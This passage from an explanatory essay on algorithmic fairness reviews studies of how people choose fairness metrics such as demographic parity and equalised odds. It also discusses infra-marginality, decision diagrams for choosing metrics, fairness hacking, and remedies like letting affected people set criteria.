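| Women predicted to reoffend | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Reoffenders missed among men | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reoffenders missed among women | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total mistakes | 2 | 2 |

Someone who thinks in terms of demographic parity will object to algorithm 1, which predicts that every man will reoffend, while someone who cares about equal false negative rates will object to algorithm 2, whose false negatives are all men.

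The method starts by giving each of four candidate metrics a probability of 25%. The candidates are demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (the same share of positive predictions is wrong in each group). The method assumes that people usually, but not always, object to the algorithm that is more unequal by their own metric. After each answer, it multiplies each metric's probability by the chance that someone using that metric would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

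For example, suppose a participant who follows demographic parity or equal error rates has a 0.6 chance of objecting to algorithm 1, compared with 0.5 for equal false discovery rates and 0.4 for equal false negative rates. If a participant objects, the probability that they follow demographic parity rises from 25% to 29%, as does the probability for equal error rates, while the probability for equal false negative rates falls to 19%. A program then picks, from 9,262 possible questions, the one that should best distinguish between the candidate metrics. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough to identify a metric, compared with at least 600 chosen at random.

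| Metric with a probability above 80% | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

Demographic parity clearly matched participants' judgments best, but it is also the only one of the four metrics that ignores the true outcomes. Anyone who looked only at the predictions would match it. A typical explanation from participants who matched it was "It expected only black females to reoffend", with no mention of whether they did.

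Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the effort of comparing disparities affected participants' answers by calculating the disparities and displaying them in a menu. Demographic parity then matched the responses of 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The paper calls both results majorities, although 9 of 20 is less than half. Without the menu, some people in the cancer scenario had apparently followed demographic parity because the other comparisons took more work.

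The result also depends on which metrics are tested. When the researchers removed demographic parity and added two other metrics, about half of the participants matched none of the metrics. For crime, the most common match was equal false positive rates, at 32%, which is the standard ProPublica applied to COMPAS.

### Choosing a metric for each feature

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) invited 30 people without AI training to choose fairness metrics directly for a model that rates credit applicants. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants selected the features on which the model should not discriminate, chose a metric for each from a list of eight or made up their own, and set the largest gap they would tolerate. The analysis covers 26 participants and 128 pairs of features and metrics.

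| Metric | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Custom definition | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates or predictive parity | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

None of the 26 people chose demographic parity, one of the most widely used metrics, but a sample this small can't show that nobody would. If a tenth of the population would choose it for at least one feature, a sample of 26 would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

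Only six participants used the same metric for every feature. One chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender and a custom definition for the purpose of the loan. Most custom definitions combined existing metrics. For example, two participants wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness for gender, so that qualified women would do as well as qualified men and no one's result would depend on their gender.

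Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. One screen from the prototype compares men and women with similar employment histories.

| Time in current job | Men rated good | Women rated good |
|---|---|---|
| More than four years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| One to four years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Less than a year, or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
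| Everyone | 124 of 145 (86%) | 46 of 55 (84%) |

In each row, women do about as well as men or better, but they do slightly worse overall because fewer of them have been in their jobs for a long time. People who think it is acceptable for lenders to consider job history have a good reason to prefer the conditional comparison, but those who think women's job histories are shorter because of discrimination have a good reason not to.

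Participants also set strict limits. The average tolerated gap was 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalised odds by foreign-worker status, well below the four-fifths rule's 20%. They may not have realised how hard it is to check such a limit in a small sample. With 145 men and 55 women, the two-point difference in the table has a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Why demographic parity won one study and lost the other

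The most likely explanation is that the participants had different options. Srivastava and colleagues considered only group metrics, and their participants knew only the ten people's race, sex and outcome. If an algorithm flags all the men and one woman, people naturally suspect that it is using sex, but these participants could express that suspicion only by objecting to the unequal predictions. In the credit study, participants could say directly that sex should make no difference to an individual's result.

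The prototype's version of counterfactual fairness suits that view particularly well. It changes one feature, such as gender, keeps the others the same, and checks whether the prediction changes. It leaves out the causal model that Kusner and colleagues' original definition requires, so a model that never receives gender passes automatically. The most popular metric in the study is therefore close to fairness through unawareness. One participant said that changing age "shouldn't change things", and the computing students seem to have thought the same about the airline.

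Whether people received explanations may also have mattered. Luo and colleagues described each metric's strengths and limitations, and an hour with those descriptions could put people off demographic parity or steer them towards whichever metric sounded most thorough. The crowd workers received no definitions in the main experiment. The settings also differed, and a review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), found that preferences for how benefits are distributed vary substantially between domains, tasks and designs.

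Luo and colleagues left out four of their 30 participants because they didn't judge fairness by comparing outcomes and wanted the model to use whatever best predicts whether a person can afford a loan. They also set aside some answers from three others who wanted certain features removed from the model. The researchers had reason to do this, since their study was about outcomes, but these seven people disagreed with the standard metrics more deeply than the other participants did.

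### When risks are spread differently

One objection to equal error rates requires a good understanding of the metrics. Suppose a court has accurate risk scores and detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 0.5. In group X, half the people have a risk of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. In group Y, half have a risk of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. Both groups have a 50% base rate of reoffending.

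| Per 100 people | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 50 | 50 |
| Detained and would have reoffended | 45 | 30 |
| Detained but would not have reoffended | 5 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 0.1 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 0.9 | 30/50 = 0.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 45/50 = 0.9 | 30/50 = 0.6 |

The court satisfies demographic parity but violates equalised odds and predictive parity. The base rates are equal and the court applies the same cut-off to everyone, but the error rates differ because they depend on how far people's risks lie from the cut-off. Economists call this infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes it in police searches. If officers can tell guilty from innocent people more easily in one group, search rates and success rates can suggest discrimination even when officers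 apply the same standard to both groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equalizing error rates in such cases means misclassifying people. To raise group X's false positive rate to 0.4, the court would have to detain about 17 people whose risk is only 0.1, while releasing everyone in group Y with a risk of 0.4. To lower group Y's rate to 0.1 instead, the court would have to release about three-quarters of the people in Y with a risk of 0.6. They conclude that it is often better to treat people with similar risks alike, using the most accurate estimates available.

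A developer could accept the arithmetic and still think the court unfair, because a harmless person in group Y is four times as likely to be detained as one in group X. The narrow spread of scores in group Y may also be due to poor information. Of the people with a score of 0.6, 62.5% could have a risk of 0.9 and the rest a risk of 0.1, with the proportions reversed among people with a score of 0.4. The court couldn't tell the high-risk and low-risk people apart. The scores would still be correct on average, but group Y would be no different from group X. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a version of this problem in which a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood can have accurate average scores and still turn away creditworthy people. If the court has this problem, the remedy is better data on group Y, and the gap in false positive rates would have been a useful warning.

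### How people judged unequal accuracy

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked people about a simplified version of this problem. Their 85 participants were mostly young and technically educated, and 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. The scenario was a hospital's cancer prediction system. In one example, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems:

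- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% for both
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

Participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. They rated it clearly above the system that gave both races the average accuracy. Its lead over the one that gave both the higher accuracy was less certain and mostly fell short of statistical significance.

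That lead, if it is real, is odd, because raising Race B to 88% would help its patients without making Race A worse off. Participants may have doubted that such a system was possible, although the question presented it as a fact. Tong and colleagues suggest anchoring, in which people judge an outcome against the first figures they see. Someone who has just read 88% and 78% may see any other pair as a change that needs justifying.

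Participants also seem to have considered the cause of the difference in accuracy. When the race with the more accurate model also had three or 20 times as much training data, the three ratings didn't differ significantly. When the race with *less* data had the more accurate model, participants usually rated preserving the difference clearly higher than the other options. This distinction makes sense because a shortage of data can be corrected, while a disease that is harder to detect in one group may remain so.

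The study shows less about infra-marginality itself. Participants saw accuracy figures but not the spread of risks, so they couldn't tell whether the same cut-off applied to everyone or who would suffer the extra mistakes. An accuracy gap between 88% and 78% could have many causes. The researchers also excluded 109 of the 194 people who finished the survey for answering too quickly, inconsistently or with almost no variation. Some of those exclusions were surely right, but they could have included someone who considered all three systems about equally fair.

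Srivastava and colleagues asked a related question, in which greater equality meant lower overall accuracy. People chose among three algorithms: one with 89% accuracy for women and 99% for men, one with 90% and 92%, and one with 86% for both. Participants gave more weight to overall accuracy when the stakes were high, as with cancer, than when they were low, as with flu. The equal algorithm is less accurate for both sexes than either of the others, so rejecting it doesn't show that people are indifferent to inequality.

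### What a preference shows without a test of understanding

None of these studies gave participants a scored test of whether they understood the metrics. Luo and colleagues concluded from what participants said while working that everyone understood them, but some of the remarks they quote leave room for doubt. One participant expected that satisfying either consistency or counterfactual fairness would make the other "also come true". This is wrong, because a model that ignores gender passes the prototype's counterfactual test but can still give very different results to two people with similar finances. Another participant justified equalised odds by saying that foreign workers, "regardless good credit or bad credit", should be approved at the same rate as natives. This could be a loose description of equalised odds or an accurate one of demographic parity, which no participant was recorded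 as choosing.

Misunderstanding a metric can also make people like it more. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* found that people who scored poorly on comprehension felt less negative about the rule. A vote for a metric by name is therefore weak evidence of what people consider fair, which matters for any proposal to let affected people choose one. Their reasons are better evidence, because these can make sense even if the person didn't understand the formula. For example, the participant who would rather flag a harmless comment than miss a toxic one stated a priority that a developer could act on.

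Choosing between concrete outcomes also requires less knowledge of definitions, but people wouldn't necessarily endorse the metric that best fits their choices. After finishing Srivastava and colleagues' task, one participant wrote, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" Under demographic parity, correct predictions can be discriminatory whenever base rates differ. Researchers could explain that consequence to everyone whose answers matched demographic parity and ask whether they still prefer it. They could also ask people who prefer equal error rates whether the court should detain 17 people with a risk of 0.1 to achieve them. People who kept their answer would have shown that they prefer the metric itself.

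## Whether better guidance would lead to better choices

People who want developers to choose fairness metrics more carefully usually propose some form of guidance, such as clearer documentation, training, a checklist, or a diagram that leads from a description of the project to a suitable metric. These remedies rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Each use of a model has a suitable fairness metric.
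2. Someone who understands the definitions can identify it.
3. Developers are free to use it.
4. Meeting the metric makes the system fairer.

Explaining the metrics to developers should make their systems fairer if all four conditions hold, but if any one fails, developers could learn every definition without anyone being treated better.

### Whether every use has a suitable metric

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, make the best case that better guidance would lead to better choices. They argue that many metrics exist because different situations call for different ones, and that a badly chosen metric can indicate discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists. Some of their reasons are practical. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the bank can't count false negatives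 or calculate equalised odds. It can still check predictive parity, which concerns only the people who got loans, and Makhlouf and colleagues recommend doing so in such cases.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) make the strongest objection in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. Political philosophers use the term "ideal theory" for an approach that first describes a perfectly just world, then treats any departure from it as an injustice to reduce. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that fairness metrics do this on a small scale, with some form of equality between groups as the ideal. But similar gaps can have very different causes. In US higher education, demographic parity would count both the gap between white and Black students and the gap between white and East Asian students as violations. Discrimination helped produce the first gap, while East Asian students became well represented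 despite discrimination. A university that looked only at the metric would have no reason to respond to the two gaps differently.

Some injustices produce no gap between groups. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are then zero for every group, so the judge satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds while violating each defendant's right to a proper hearing.

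They recommend starting from an actual complaint and asking what causes the problem, who is responsible for fixing it and what a proposed change would do. They accept that a metric can prompt such an investigation. Their argument therefore refutes the idea that passing the right metric could settle whether a system is fair, but it is compatible with the weaker premise that some metrics suit a use better than others. The bank, for example, can't calculate equalised odds, whichever view of fairness it holds.

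### A decision diagram applied to hiring

Makhlouf and colleagues turn their advice into a decision diagram based on 13 criteria. They say a user can typically tell whether a criterion holds without expertise in the field. The table shows slightly simplified versions of the main questions for the company in the hiring example.

| Question | Where the answer leads |
|---|---|
| Is the concern that the model uses the sensitive attribute, or that its results are unequal? | Use of the attribute: causal metrics. Unequal results: continue. |
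| Is deliberate manipulation of the figures likely, or discrimination against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups? | Yes: individual fairness. No: continue. |
| Is there a regulation or standard to meet? | Yes: demographic parity. No: continue. |
| Are the records of who is qualified reliable and free of historical bias? | No: demographic parity, or a conditional version. Yes: continue. |
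| Does precision or recall matter more? | Precision: predictive parity and related metrics. Recall: equal opportunity, equalised odds and related metrics. |
| Is the cut-off fixed? | No: metrics for scores, such as calibration. Yes: continue. |
| Are false positives or false negatives worse? | This narrows the choice to a single metric. |

The company is worried about unequal results, so it moves past the first question. The next question is harder to answer because few employers can rule out discrimination against a specific group such as older women. Suppose the company answers no, because a yes would require it to define how similar any two applicants are.

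The question about regulations should be factual, but Makhlouf and colleagues wrongly state that the EEOC's guidelines make a difference of more than 20% in acceptance rates illegal. The four-fifths rule concerns the ratio of acceptance rates, and it isn't a legal limit. A US developer who trusted the paper would stop at this question and choose demographic parity for a reason the regulators never gave. Suppose the company knows the actual rule and continues.

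Next, the hiring company must say whether its records are free of historical bias, which Makhlouf and colleagues define as accurate data that lead to "unwanted and socially unfavorable" outcomes. Their example is that women made up only 5% of the chief executives of the largest US companies. Even if the company is certain that 60 applicants in group A and 30 in group B are qualified, it still has to decide whether a model should reproduce that gap, and no metric's definition answers that question. Conditional demographic parity requires a similar judgement. It allows for differences that a factor such as education explains, but only if the company considers that factor a legitimate reason.

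Precision is the positive predictive value, and recall is the true positive rate. Makhlouf and colleagues say that in lending, fairness depends more on recall, because deserving applicants should get loans. They acknowledge that the bank would put precision first, since a default costs it more than it earns from a good loan. In hiring, qualified applicants have reason to favour recall while an employer that pays for the interviews has reason to favour precision, so the company has to decide whose interests come first.

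Depending on its answers, the company will reach different verdicts on the same model:

| Company's view | Recommended metric | Group A | Group B | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records reflect past injustice | Demographic parity | 0.56 | 0.38 | Fails |
| The records are sound, and selecting unqualified people is worse | Predictive parity | 0.857 | 0.632 | Fails |
| The records are sound, and rejecting qualified people is worse | Equal opportunity | 0.80 | 0.80 | Passes |

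Developers could understand every metric, follow Makhlouf and colleagues' diagram correctly and still disagree about whether a model is fair. The researchers admit that the diagram's question about precision and recall often has no clear answer. They consider adding a default for such cases but expect it would often lead to a poor choice, and they warn users to treat the diagram only as a guide.

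A diagram can at least show developers where they disagree. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) presents a similar diagram, the Fairness Compass, and suggests that users publish the path they took through it with a reason for each answer. *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021) assumes that a commonly accepted decision tree will eventually exist. Even then, developers could answer its questions differently.

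### When a sensible answer leads to harm

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) shows how a well-meaning user of the Fairness Compass can end up with a harmful metric. In the paper's example, a bank wants to improve a disadvantaged group's access to credit. It answers the Compass's questions by saying that it has a policy of supporting the group and wants proportional representation, and the Compass recommends demographic parity. But earlier research cited in the paper found that demographic parity in lending can leave such a group poorer, because the bank may make more loans that people can't afford.

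Suppose the bank lends to 30 of the group's 100 applicants, and 27 of them repay. To match its approval rate for a richer group, it makes 20 more loans, but only five of the new borrowers repay. If a borrower gains one point by repaying and loses two by defaulting, the first 30 loans bring the group a gain of 21 points and the other 20 a loss of 25, which leaves the group four points worse off than if the bank had made no loans.

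The same diagram can lead to a more suitable metric, equal false positive rates, which limits unaffordable loans. But to reach that metric, a bank that wants to help the group has to answer that it has no policy of supporting that group. Someone would choose that answer only if they already knew how the loans would affect borrowers, not just how demographic parity is defined.

Buijsman proposes basing the choice on the philosopher John Rawls's moral theory, which holds that inequalities are acceptable only if opportunities are open to all and the worst-off benefit. A developer would identify the most vulnerable group and prioritise the metric that affects it most. This would have steered the bank away from demographic parity. But *Measuring the right thing* (2025) objects that Buijsman justifies using Rawls only by noting his influence. It adds that most fairness metrics measure equality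 between groups, whereas Rawls cared about how well the worst-off group fares, not about perfect equality. Buijsman's approach gives a developer a clearer reason for choosing a metric, but colleagues who reject Rawls have no reason to accept it.

### How free developers are to choose

The law leaves developers a good deal of freedom, but Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, argue that it also leaves them open to unpredictable criticism. They imagine a court that has to choose between three scores for predicting whether defendants are dangerous:

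- **Score A** is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants.
- **Score B** makes errors equally often for every group but is slightly less accurate for all of them.
- **Score C** is as accurate as A and as even as B but requires more sensitive personal data.

Bambauer and Zarsky find that government frameworks in the US and Europe promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without saying which should come first. Regulators can then criticise a company for whichever one it gave up. In its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), for example, the White House criticised a lender that charged graduates of a historically Black university more to refinance a student loan than otherwise identical applicants. The test behind this criticism compared Howard University graduates with New York University graduates, whose degrees tend to lead to higher incomes.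 The Blueprint doesn't address Bambauer and Zarsky's question of whether the lender would still be biased if it offered Howard graduates the same rate as graduates of a mostly white university with similar career prospects.

They propose that where the law sets no priority, almost any conscientious, well-considered trade-off should count as "fair enough", provided that the system isn't needlessly bad by some other standard of fairness. This rules out the full lottery in the hiring example. The company that drew all 56 people from group B at random would interview about 17 qualified ones. If it kept the 38 people the model had chosen and drew only the other 18 at random, it would interview about 26 at the same selection rate. But the proposal gives no way to choose between demographic parity and equalised odds, and a company could write a thoughtful defence of whichever one its model already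 satisfies.

The stronger reason to doubt that better guidance would lead to better choices is that developers have less freedom than the law allows. A manager may already have decided what counts as success. Their employer may also lack data on race, which makes a diagram that recommends comparing racial groups of little use.

### Whether meeting the metric makes the system fairer

This premise is most plausible when a model makes a harmful mistake more often for one group. The uneven hiring model rejected nine of B's 30 qualified applicants, or 30%, compared with 10% in A. If the company improved the model so that it rejected only three of the 30, the model would satisfy equal opportunity and six more qualified people would get an interview, so it is hard to see how the change could be less fair.

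But a developer can satisfy a fairness metric in ways that hurt people the metric was supposed to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. Researchers trained a model to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender directly. The model reached parity by favouring applicants to subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction. As a result, women who applied to subfields dominated by men, such as machine learning, became less likely to get in.

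More recently, Ferrara developed a test for differences in treatment that can exist even when selection rates are equal. A model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. The test calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently in Ferrara's sense. The test can reveal a problem that demographic parity misses, but it may also flag a model that applies one reasonable rule to everyone. For example, if a job requires experience and one group has more of it, the contributions will differ between groups.

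### Reporting several metrics

If developers can't agree on one metric, they could report several. Narla (2026) argues for this in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, using results from eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. Two of the eight use the same data. For each evaluation, Narla trained three ordinary models, then used Fairlearn to adjust two or three of them by setting a separate cut-off for each group, which gave 21 combinations of adjusted model and evaluation.

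| Gap in selection rates before the change | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The test data from COMPAS, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using records the model hadn't been trained on. The evidence that the method harms models with small gaps is weaker. The largest increase was from 0.009 to 0.031, still well below the limit of 0.1 that researchers often use.

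A single metric can mislead. A model that predicted loan defaults flagged people in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as people in the highest. With new cut-offs set to meet a fairness requirement, the ratio fell to 0.97, but the model now flagged about 40% of people in every quarter, up from less than 4%, although only about 20% of borrowers default. The new cut-offs were also chosen using a different measure of accuracy, so the fairness requirement may not have caused all of this increase. The rates for each group would have revealed the problem immediately, but a second metric might not have, because the demographic parity difference also fell, from 0.024 to 0.018.

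Calculating many metrics also gives a company more opportunity to publish only the flattering ones. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until they get a statistically significant result. They demonstrate two forms of fairness hacking with data from a US survey of medical spending.

A company could calculate many fairness metrics and report the one it likes. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model to predict how much health care people would use, then compared its results for Black and white people on 12 metrics. Four suggested bias against white people and eight suggested bias against Black people, so a company could claim bias against either group.

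In the other scenario, a company keeps the metric but varies the list of sensitive attributes. The survey data contain 134 yes-or-no attributes. Even if the model were unbiased on all of them, about seven would show a significant gap by chance at the usual 5% level. The standard correction requires stronger evidence the more attributes a company tests, so a company that wanted to dismiss a racial gap could test dozens of irrelevant attributes alongside race. The gap in true positive rates by race was 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8, but after correction for 134 tests the interval included zero.

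Meding and Hagendorff show that fairness hacking is possible, but they don't show that developers often do it. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of the hiring platform pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone. This example doesn't show that the company had calculated other metrics and hidden them.

Better guidance might make deliberate fairness hacking easier. A company defending the lottery would report demographic parity and omit equalised odds, and a developer who understands both metrics knows which one to omit. A company could also misuse a decision diagram by starting from the metric its model passes and working back to the answers that lead to it.

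To prevent this, Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers choose and justify their attributes and metrics before they see the results. They doubt that developers should report every metric, because the results may contradict one another. But they see a benefit, since a company that publishes them all has to explain why it dismisses some. A company that knows the true outcomes could also publish the four counts for each group, so outsiders could calculate the group metrics.

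### Letting affected people choose

Another remedy is to let the people a model affects make the value judgements. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (February 2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked 18 people without AI training to write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first described fairness in their own words. Researchers then explained eight existing metrics and helped them turn their ideas into measurable criteria.

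| Kind of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 |
| A new measure of the model's results | 6 |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 |

The 18 rules about features would be hard to find in a fairness toolkit. But ten of them only required the company to leave certain features out of the model, which is close to fairness through unawareness. Three of the six new measures were the false negative rate for all applicants together, which wouldn't reveal a difference between groups.

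The most common combination was counterfactual fairness with demographic parity. One participant wanted a change of gender to make no difference to anyone's result, and wanted men and women to get good ratings at the same rate. Both wishes are reasonable, but together they are very similar to the requirements that the graduate admissions model met at the expense of women in machine learning. A lender could satisfy both by rewarding an irrelevant feature that is more common among women. Someone would need to explain this to the participant before treating the combination as a considered choice.

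At the end of the session, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts. The score doesn't show how much they learned, because they hadn't taken the test beforehand and no comparison group took it without attending a session. Participants also found the workload fairly low and were satisfied with their performance. These are good signs for anyone who wants to run such sessions, but Luo and colleagues didn't examine whether a lender that adopted the criteria would treat people better.

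### What people did with the remedies

Studies of the other remedies also tend to record what people said or did while using them, without comparing their choices with those of people who had no help.

| Remedy | Evidence from users | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram | At Spotify, four of 15 practitioners found one question easy but gave the answer that the researchers judged less suitable | Nobody chose without the diagram |
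| Toolkit tutorial | Ten novices began to discuss unequal treatment, but six still took the toolkit at face value | No group received only an explanation of fairness |
| Contact with researchers or mixed teams | All ten practitioners who had it judged metrics by how they suited the case | They may have been more reflective already |
| Better explanations in toolkits | Practitioners asked for them | A request isn't evidence of a better choice |
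| Sessions with affected people | Participants wrote 47 criteria and found the work manageable | Nobody tested what the criteria would do |

There is some evidence that the tutorial and the contact with researchers lead to more thoughtful choices. The evidence for improving explanations and for holding sessions with affected people is mainly that users want them or can cope with them.

A short comprehension check before a toolkit displays its results could catch some misunderstandings. But FairAware's users often couldn't explain an impact ratio even when they had chosen the correct definition, so many people could pass a single multiple-choice question without understanding the ratio. A check could instead ask developers to predict what would happen to qualified applicants if the company equalised selection rates. Comprehension checks would work only for questions that have a right answer,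 which excludes most of the difficult ones in the hiring diagram.

A checklist can include those questions without answering them. Bambauer and Zarsky organise their article so that an AI ethics officer could use it as a checklist. They begin by asking whether an organisation should rank people at all. If its measure of merit is very unreliable, a lottery or a queue may be fairer than any model. Calculating a fairness metric would not lead a developer to consider this, and a developer whose team has already been told to build the model may not be able to act on it.

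Meding and Hagendorff also recommend checklists and toolkits that calculate confidence intervals automatically, but they didn't test either on developers. Automatic intervals work even for people who skip the documentation, as many of the participants who pasted example code would have done.

Even a well-designed trial of these remedies would need a way to decide which choices were better. The Spotify researchers relied on their own judgement of which metrics suited each problem. That is reasonable when someone wants to compare countries but picks a metric for individuals. But in the hiring example, the researchers would first have to decide for themselves whether the company's records reflect past injustice and whether it is worse to reject a qualified applicant or to interview an unqualified one.
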